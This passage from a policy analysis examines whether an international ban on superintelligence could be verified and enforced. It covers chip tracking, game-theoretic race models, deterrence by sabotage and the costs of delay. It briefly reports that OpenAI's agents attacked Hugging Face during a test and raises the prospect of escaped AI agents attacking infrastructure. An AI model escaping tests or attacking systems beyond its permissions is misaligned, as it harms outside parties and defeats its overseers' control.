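Electricity records could reveal some of the small sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, far too much to hide in a house. About 943,000 US commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but most use much less at night, while a training cluster runs all the time. In one sample of larger buildings, fewer than 1% had such a steady load. Power companies have found sites with similar power use before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing electricity at an estimated 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility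 cut the theft by more than 80%, partly by comparing the power it sent down each line with what customers' meters recorded.

A cluster that shares a meter with a large factory would be much harder to find, and inspectors would have to visit the factory. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the US would need about 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as its workplace safety agency does now. That seems affordable for something this important. But the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so domestic inspectors would have to do nearly all the work. They could catch a company hiding chips from its government, but a rival state that suspected the government itself of hiding chips would have little reason to trust them. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

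### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must then check that nobody is using them for forbidden training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification notes that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately, using current technology. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. If nothing else gave enough assurance, the draft would require the owners to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

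More convenient methods are still at the research stage. Engineers could build chips that report their own location or refuse unapproved work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to make such features secure against a state secretly trying to defeat them. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the technology still has to advance beyond prototypes. Another idea is to record all data entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors can check it against what the owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this, but inspectors would still have to interpret the raw evidence it yields. The think tank IAPS suggests in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that governments could first test methods like these on export controls.

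Drawing on experience with arms control, AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, recommends continuous monitoring of AI chips, with inspection visits as a backup. It reports that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states that inspect each other directly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds that states could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

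Whistleblowers may be the best way to discover violations that technical monitoring misses. A secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. But small projects, which are the hardest to detect by other means, are also the least likely to produce a whistleblower because they employ fewer people.

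No combination of methods would catch everyone. War on the Rocks makes the same point about the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, in which governments had to decide how much uncertainty to accept. For AI, the acceptable level of uncertainty depends on how much someone could do with the chips that inspectors miss, and the amount they could do is growing.

### How better methods wear down a fixed limit

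If researchers need *g* times less compute each year to train an equally capable model, a government that wants to hold capabilities where 10²⁴ operations would put them today must lower the limit after *t* years to

10²⁴ / *g*ᵗ.

Barnett reports estimates of *g* ranging from 3 to 60. A treaty would presumably slow research, and Parshall cites Rahman's assumption that *g* would then be 1.5. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the first superintelligence would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods. Nobody knows the real number, but using 10²⁷ illustrates how much depends on *g*.

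| Yearly gain (*g*) | Limit needed after two years | Time 16 H100s would take to reach it | Time until 10²⁴ operations are enough for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.4 × 10²³ | 11 months | 17 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks | 6 years |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours | 20 months |

A fixed limit could therefore last for many years or fail before inspectors had finished registering the chips. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the slower historical rate. A similar jump during a ban might come without warning, especially if the people who made it were breaking the law.

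### Models that already exist

A limit on training does not affect models people already have. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download, and the best of these models are only months behind the best closed ones. Barnett writes that the parameters of the top open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Those parameters would fit in the memory of a 16-chip cluster that nobody has to register. Such a cluster could also give an existing model 10²³ operations of further training, the most the draft allows, in about 73 days. Someone with a small hidden cluster would probably get much further by improving a downloaded model than by training a new one.

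This matters most if existing models can do AI research. Scher and colleagues proposed letting people keep running these models, partly because, in August 2025, the models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents finish many of the company's shorter research tasks without help. If models can find better training methods, governments would have to monitor how people use them as well as how they train them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running one takes only a few, so governments would have far more places to monitor.

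Governments could not easily eliminate a dangerous model either. Barnett points out that developers store many copies of a model during training, and that nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Once the parameters were on the internet, governments would have no practical way to get them back.

### What it would take to keep up

Governments could keep lowering the limits. Under the draft, the head of the technical staff could do this immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. But governments would also have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters. If efficiency tripled every year, that limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Within a few more years, the rules would cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor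 those and think it would be wrong to try.

Restricting research would slow the decline itself. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its present level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a yearly gain of 3 would become about 1.12, and the six years in the table would become about 63. Both assumptions are generous, though. Rahman's figure of 1.5 implies much faster progress than that, and the people who continued illegally might be unusually talented or determined.

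A ban would be difficult to enforce because AI research can be very hard to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft would let anyone own twice that much computing power without registering. Researchers could therefore get a long way before they needed a bigger cluster, which would make them easier to catch. They would eventually need one to confirm their results, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models.

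Inspectors would therefore have to watch people. Scher thinks that probably tens of thousands of people at most can advance frontier AI, which is few enough to make this conceivable. He lists 28 possible measures, including regular interviews, auditors who work inside companies, monitoring software on researchers' computers, search warrants and sting operations. He also lists lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that they work reliably for screening. If AI took over most of the research, monitoring it would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but AI would be much easier to copy and hide than a human researcher.

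Someone would also have to decide which ideas to forbid. Suppose a hospital researcher finds a way to train a cancer-detection model with a tenth of the usual data. The draft encourages medical AI, but if the method also worked for general models, publishing it could be a crime. The researcher might not know whether publishing was legal until an official had read the paper. Since 1946, US law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and it is still unclear whether this is constitutional. AI research would be much harder to restrict, because many more people use the same methods for harmless work.

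The last option is to act early, while training a frontier model still takes a large cluster and only a few companies can make the chips. Barnett argues that governments should start tracking chips, keep chip production concentrated, pay for better monitoring technology and require companies to report what their models can do. He admits that nobody can say when it would be too late, and sees this as a reason not to wait. His employer, MIRI, wants a ban, but governments that only want to slow AI down or make it safer would need most of the same tools.

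Acting early means governments would pay for these measures, and impose them on companies, before knowing whether they would ever need a ban. That seems worth it, since keeping track of chips costs little compared with trying to find them later. But none of these preparations would slow the improvement in training methods. Only the draft's limits on research would do that, and they would be the hardest part to enforce.

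## Whether rival states would agree to a ban and keep it

Inspectors can check data centres only where governments let them in. The US and China have most of the computing power and expertise needed to build superintelligence, so a worldwide ban depends mainly on whether each would rather keep the ban than try to build superintelligence first.

### The race as a game

Suppose two equally matched states each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one builds, it wins the race, and if both build, each is equally likely to win. If the winner keeps control of the system, it gets 10 and the other state gets −10. If the winner loses control, both get −100. The table gives one state's expected payoff under two beliefs about how likely the winner is to lose control.

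| This state's choice | 5% risk, rival holds back | 5% risk, rival builds | 20% risk, rival holds back | 20% risk, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −14.5 | 0 | −28 |
| Build | 4.5 | −5 | −12 | −20 |

At a 5% risk, each state does better by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and get −5, although both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back gives little assurance, because each side gains by breaking it.

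At a 20% risk, a state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because winning isn't worth the danger. If it expects the rival to build, it should build too. This is a coordination game, in which a ban and a race are both stable and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the risk reaches about 9%. If joining the race made every state hurry and raised the risk from 20% to more than 28%, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival was building.

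Governments' beliefs about whether they can control superintelligence also affect how likely cheating can be before a ban fails. If a government sees a 20% risk of losing control, holding back is the better choice as long as its rival is less than 60% likely to build superintelligence. At a 10% risk, that threshold falls to 10%. More worried governments could therefore keep a ban with mediocre inspections, while less worried ones would need nearly perfect inspections.

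Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the real race is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. They imagine a US government that is 90% confident it could control superintelligence, thinks China is 20% likely to build it if the US does not, and considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. Building then carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back a 20% risk, so building looks safer. But if an agreement made China less than 10% likely to build, holding back would be safer.

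The result also depends on how much each government fears defeat. In the table, losing control is ten times as bad as losing the race. A government that thought them equally bad would build alone at any risk below 50%. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. A ban also holds only if both governments fear losing control enough. If one believes the risk is 5% and the other 20%, the first will build, and the second will then build as well.

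Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out a fuller model. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused, and ask how bad a catastrophe must be for pausing to pay. A state whose rival pauses should also pause if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1.

*C* is how bad losing control is relative to a safe win, which is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage over the loser, and *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and *B* measures the head start from racing while the rival pauses. If the winner takes everything, the states are equally matched and *B* is 1.5, both should race when *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a coordination game, in which each should do what the other does. Above 8.9 each should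 pause whatever the other does. Almost anyone who believed that a racing winner had a 15% chance of losing control would rate human extinction as far worse than 8.9.

If one state is so far ahead that it has a 90% chance of winning when both race equally hard, it should pause once *C* reaches about 1, even if its rival keeps racing. The trailing state should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.7, because racing is its only real chance of winning. It might therefore be harder to persuade the trailing state to accept a ban.

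Two of the paper's authors work for FLI, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the model's assumptions favor one. In the model, pausing removes all the danger, and one state still eventually gets a safe superintelligence. That describes a successful conditional prohibition, whereas a permanent ban would give neither state a superintelligence. The model also leaves out cheating, although the authors acknowledge that a lack of verification could make a moratorium unworkable. It does refute the claim that self-interest must always lead states to race.

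### Where governments stand

The US government opposes binding international rules on AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a leader who believes this has a reason to break a ban whether or not rivals keep it, whatever the true risk.

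Washington has nevertheless started to discuss AI risks with Beijing. After Xi Jinping's visit in September, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council issued almost the same text but wrote "AI" throughout (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), so the dialogue covers AI in general. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two sides would also speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the Chinese statement gave few details.

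A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a war. If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But neither country has promised to build less powerful AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific mechanism. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The same week, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad,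 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China sounds more willing to accept international rules, but Xi's wish to keep AI under human control doesn't rule out building a superintelligence that China believes it can control. Amodei of Anthropic called for a global slowdown in September, but he also wanted the US to keep restricting chip sales to preserve its lead. Beijing has an obvious reason to distrust a slowdown that would leave the US ahead. Asked about Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and urged all parties to work together.

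China may not be racing to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it doesn't yet appear to be, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American policy hasn't been consistent with an all-out race either, since the US has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, and public behaviour reveals little about secret programmes. Still, if American officials mistakenly believe that China is racing, they could start a race themselves.

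Other governments prefer regulation and information-sharing to a ban. In September, Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked whether Britain was discussing international rules on superintelligence with other governments. In its reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government described work with allies to understand and measure AI risks but mentioned no talks about such rules. The EU regulates powerful models without banning superintelligence. Since August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, The Next Web reported.

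On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Guterres can't compel any state to join. Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the US and China did not sign. Even so, shared alerts could help governments form a similar view of the danger, which a ban depends on heavily.

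### Public opinion and campaigns in parliaments

In an FLI poll of about 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025, 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. A condition such as "proven safe" is easy to agree with when the question mentions no drawbacks. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had added "even if China continues".

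Roussel and colleagues treat a Reuters/Ipsos poll as confirmation, but that poll dates from May 2023 and asked whether AI posed risks to humanity. Sixty-one percent of Americans thought it did, which someone can believe without wanting a ban. In a YouGov poll the same year, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. These independent polls suggest that the worry is widespread, but they don't show that most Americans support a ban.

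Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that public concern doesn't necessarily change policy, but they think experts' warnings quickly did. They cite the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety, that year's summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. But the examples end in 2024, and Trump has since moved American policy in the other direction. At the New Delhi summit, Kratsios welcomed what he described as a shift in international discussion from safety to action and then to impact.

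Campaigners are trying to reverse this through parliaments. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) links the American and British bills to growing fears that powerful systems could escape human control. More than 70 British MPs and peers have backed Sobel's bill, and Connor Leahy has made the case to a Canadian parliamentary committee. Neither Britain nor Canada could end the race alone. A British ban would bind Google DeepMind's laboratories in London but not its competitors in California or Hangzhou. These campaigns could matter more if they persuaded America's allies to press Washington for an agreement.

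### What earlier bans achieved

In 1946, the US proposed the Baruch Plan to prevent a nuclear arms race. An international authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards, and no state could have vetoed its own punishment. The US, which had the only bombs, would have given them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

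The Soviet Union was behind the US in developing the atomic bomb, and it had little reason to accept controls while the US still had the weapon. A ban on superintelligence would be easier to accept in one respect, because nobody has built it and no state would have to disarm first. But a ban would leave the US with better chips and models, and China might also fear being kept behind.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has been more successful. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. The treaty offered other states help with civilian nuclear power in return for renouncing the bomb, and many also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the bomb without ever joining, and North Korea withdrew before testing one in 2006. The five recognised nuclear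 powers also kept their weapons, so the treaty is better evidence that great powers can restrain others than that they will restrain themselves.

The Biological Weapons Convention bound the great powers but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A state can therefore hide a huge violation for years, even if thousands of its people know about it.

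Human cloning is a more encouraging case. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only live birth from 277 cloned embryos, and the same method might produce a human baby. Many countries banned this, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person since, although no inspectors search for secret cloning laboratories.

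| Case | Reason to cheat | Ease of detection | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very strong | Fairly easy with access to mines and plants | Very high | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Strong for threatened states | Fairly easy for large plants, harder for secret ones | Very high | Slow spread, with some failures |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Moderate | Hard | Disputed | Massive Soviet violation |
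| Human cloning | Weak | Hard for a small laboratory | Almost none | No confirmed cloned person |
| Superintelligence | Depends on beliefs about control | Easy for huge clusters, hard for small ones | Potentially decisive | Unknown |

The ban on human cloning has probably lasted because hardly anyone gains by breaking it. Cloning has no obvious military use, and a cloned baby would face a high risk of serious defects. A state that was sure it could control superintelligence would have as strong a reason to cheat on a ban as it had with the atomic bomb, but a state that expected to lose control of it would have almost as little reason to build it as to clone people. The nuclear precedents are the better guide at present. They may be too pessimistic if governments come to take loss of control seriously, because a nuclear bomb can't act on its own against the state that built it.

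### Deterrence instead of agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep a voluntary moratorium. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. Armed forces want some of the abilities a ban would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that each state threaten to sabotage any rival project that might achieve superintelligence. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. A state would start by spying on a suspicious project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or the model, launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, or bomb the building. In the most extreme cases, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

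In the game with a 5% risk, sabotage could make a race unattractive without changing anyone's beliefs about control. If the owner of a sabotaged project loses 5, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of sabotage exceeds about 47%. The main attraction of MAIM is that a government that expects its rival to keep control has just as much reason to stop that rival as one that expects a catastrophe.

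The threat of sabotage works only if states can recognise a dangerous project in time. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise. A data centre that trains a superintelligence could look much like one that trains a better chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues think that automated research might fit a decade of AI progress into a year, which would leave a rival little time to notice. But they argue that spying on most AI companies requires only an undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in office messaging software, and that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Even with better access, a spy would still have to judge what a model could do. Even OpenAI took 11 days to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

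Sabotage might also fail, or start a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the US or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the US did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

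Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to rely mainly on cyberattacks to stop rival projects. They want states to build more cyberweapons, agree in advance what each kind of attack would mean, and put large data centres far from cities. A developer could try to protect its chips underground, but they estimate that construction would then take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They also suggest that states promise not to fortify their projects, just as the US and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. The US left that treaty in 2002, so such a promise might not last if the balance of power changed.

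These safeguards don't work well together. An attack that looks like an ordinary software fault is unlikely to start a war, but a government that doesn't know it was attacked hasn't learned that trying again could bring another attack. Open attacks deter better but are more likely to provoke retaliation.

Like a treaty, deterrence would require states to define a forbidden project, inspect data centres and agree how to respond to violations. MIRI's draft treaty allows sabotage and bombing as a last resort. A credible threat could make a ban easier to keep, since states would gain less by cheating. Without an agreed limit, each government would have to guess which of its projects might provoke an attack, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers.

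## What prevention would cost and the dangers it could create

A ban on superintelligence would mean giving up its possible benefits, even if every state complied. Superintelligence might cure diseases that will otherwise kill people now alive, and might make everyone much richer, so each year without it could mean more deaths and lower incomes. How large these losses seem depends mostly on whether one counts people who have not been born yet. Enforcing the ban could also create new dangers.

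### Delay when future generations count

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) opens with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation supported 10 billion people around each star, 10²³ people could live there at once, and each second of delay in settling it would mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives.

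Yet Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay removes only a small part of a very long future, whereas extinction removes all of it. If the future could last a billion years, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. A century-long ban would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

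This result holds only if the future is long. In Thorstad's model, with a 20% risk of extinction in every century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds only about five years to humanity's expected future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base their policies on arguments of this kind, because the arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

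### Delay when only people now alive count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, left future generations out and got a very different answer. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

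(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That figure comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, the limit would be about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years.

Waiting can also make the launch safer. Suppose that launching today carries a risk *p*, and that safety research shrinks this risk at a rate *k* (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The best time to wait, in years, is

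*t* = (1/*k*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
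| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. Fast progress soon finishes the work, and waiting achieves nothing if there is no progress. Discounting later years by 3% lengthens most of the waits. When the risk is 50% and never falls, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching.

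Bostrom uses a death rate of 1/40 a year, which is too high for short delays. It would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 60 million, because much of the world's population is young. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, then with his figures, launching at once is better at any risk below about 19%. With the actual death rate, that threshold falls to about 6%. The correction matters less for delays of several decades, since today's young people would grow old.

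Bostrom also considers a pause after developers are able to build AGI but before they deploy it widely, when researchers could study the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months and then at 25% for a year. Those 16 months would remove almost half of the risk. Removing as much through research before this stage would take nearly 13 years at the 5% annual rate that Bostrom assumes. He therefore favours "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then slowing down.

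These rates are guesses, though, and the model places all the risk of an AI catastrophe at launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before their release. If a much more capable system could escape in the same way, the months of study might be the most dangerous part of the plan.

Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people care about what happens after they die, and wouldn't accept a large risk of being killed soon in exchange for a very long life. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit said that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to live, which favours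 speed, and that he wouldn't endorse the narrow view as the whole of ethics. Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy. But the deaths he counts matter on almost any moral view, so people who favour a ban need to account for them.

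### How much delay a percentage point of risk is worth

A simpler calculation doesn't assume that people would live for 1,400 years. If superintelligence would halve the 60 million deaths a year, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. In a population of 8 billion, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, so removing it would be worth about 2.7 years of delay (80 ÷ 30).

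On these assumptions, a ten-year ban would lead to 300 million more deaths, and it would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 3.75 percentage points to make up for them. Someone who put that risk at 5%, like the median AI researcher in the surveys, would support the ban only if it removed at least three-quarters of the risk. For someone who put the risk at 20%, removing a fifth of it would be enough.

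The answer changes greatly with how much superintelligence would add to medicine.

| Effect of superintelligence | Lives lost per year of delay | Delay worth accepting to remove one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents nearly all deaths | 60 million | 16 months |
| Halves deaths | 30 million | 2.7 years |
| Halves deaths, but narrower AI would achieve four-fifths of that anyway | 6 million | 13 years |
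| Cuts deaths by 5% | 3 million | 27 years |

Ordinary medicine might also find the same treatments later. If it would find them ten years after superintelligence could have, even a permanent ban would lose at most ten years' worth of those lives, or 300 million. A ban of any length would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 3.75 percentage points.

Counting every death equally may also overstate the harm of delay. Most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill children too. If new treatments gave each patient ten more years, and extinction took 40 years from the average person, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify nearly 11 years of delay instead of 2.7. If the treatments stopped ageing, an 80-year-old who died before they arrived might lose as many years as a child, and 2.7 years would be about right.

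### What greater wealth is worth

Superintelligence could also make people richer, and the economist Charles Jones has tried to work out how much risk that would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value, as a family's second car usually improves their lives less than the first. Jones writes a person's well-being in a year as

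*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*).

Here *c* is consumption, *ū* is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When *γ* is close to 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount of well-being. When *γ* is 2, each doubling closes half the remaining gap to an upper limit on well-being.

Jones estimates the value of life from what Americans pay to avoid danger, which suggests that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. With *γ* at 2, the future without AI is then worth 325 times a person's yearly consumption, and 10% growth raises this to 342. By this calculation, people should accept the AI if the risk is below 1 − 325/342, or about 5%. Infinite wealth would raise the value only to 350, which would justify a 7% risk.

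Longer lives change this result a lot. If the AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the future would be worth 458 and the acceptable risk would be 29%. This is because a second century of life is worth almost as much as the first, apart from discounting, whereas extra consumption is worth less the richer people already are.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value (*γ*) | Acceptable risk for faster growth | Acceptable risk for faster growth and half the death rate |
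|---|---|---|
| Slowly (1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, which Jones seems to find more plausible, growth alone would not justify the 5% risk that the median AI researcher expects. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on medical gains. If people could get most of those gains from safer technology, the acceptable risk would fall back towards the level that growth alone would justify.

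Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution in this model. If people discount later generations very little and AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk of extinction can exceed 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. In Jones's simpler example, with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%. These results are hard to accept, partly because in the model a 10% chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people think extinction would be much worse.

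The model also compares using the AI now only with never using it, and leaves out the option of a delay, which might make the AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to the model and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumed that someone will develop advanced AI and asked how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Across 10 million simulations that left out future generations, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national output a year. In a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero because the risk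 was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, the US lost about 4% of a year's output in responding to Covid-19.

A ban that cost a few per cent of output a year could be worth it if it reduced the risk by even one percentage point. The lives lost to slower medical progress are a stronger objection to a ban than the lost income.

### Dangers that depend on the design of a ban

Any effective ban would delay whatever benefits only superintelligence could provide. Some other drawbacks depend much more on what the ban covers and how it ends.

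Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, warned that a pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If governments stop companies from training new models, factories may still make chips and researchers may still find better methods. When the pause ends, companies can use all of these at once. If each year the compute available for the largest training run doubles and methods become three times as efficient, then without a pause, each year's best model would have six times the effective compute of the last. After a three-year pause, the first new model would have 216 times the effective compute of the last model trained before it, and researchers would have had no intermediate models in which to find new faults while they were still small.

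One reply to *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* agreed that a jump is more likely if governments lift all limits at once. They could instead raise the limits gradually, for example by a factor of six each year. A ban could also prevent much of the build-up by restricting chip production and research, as MIRI's draft treaty does. If the number of chips stayed the same and methods improved by a factor of only 1.5 each year, the build-up over three years would be a factor of about 3.4.

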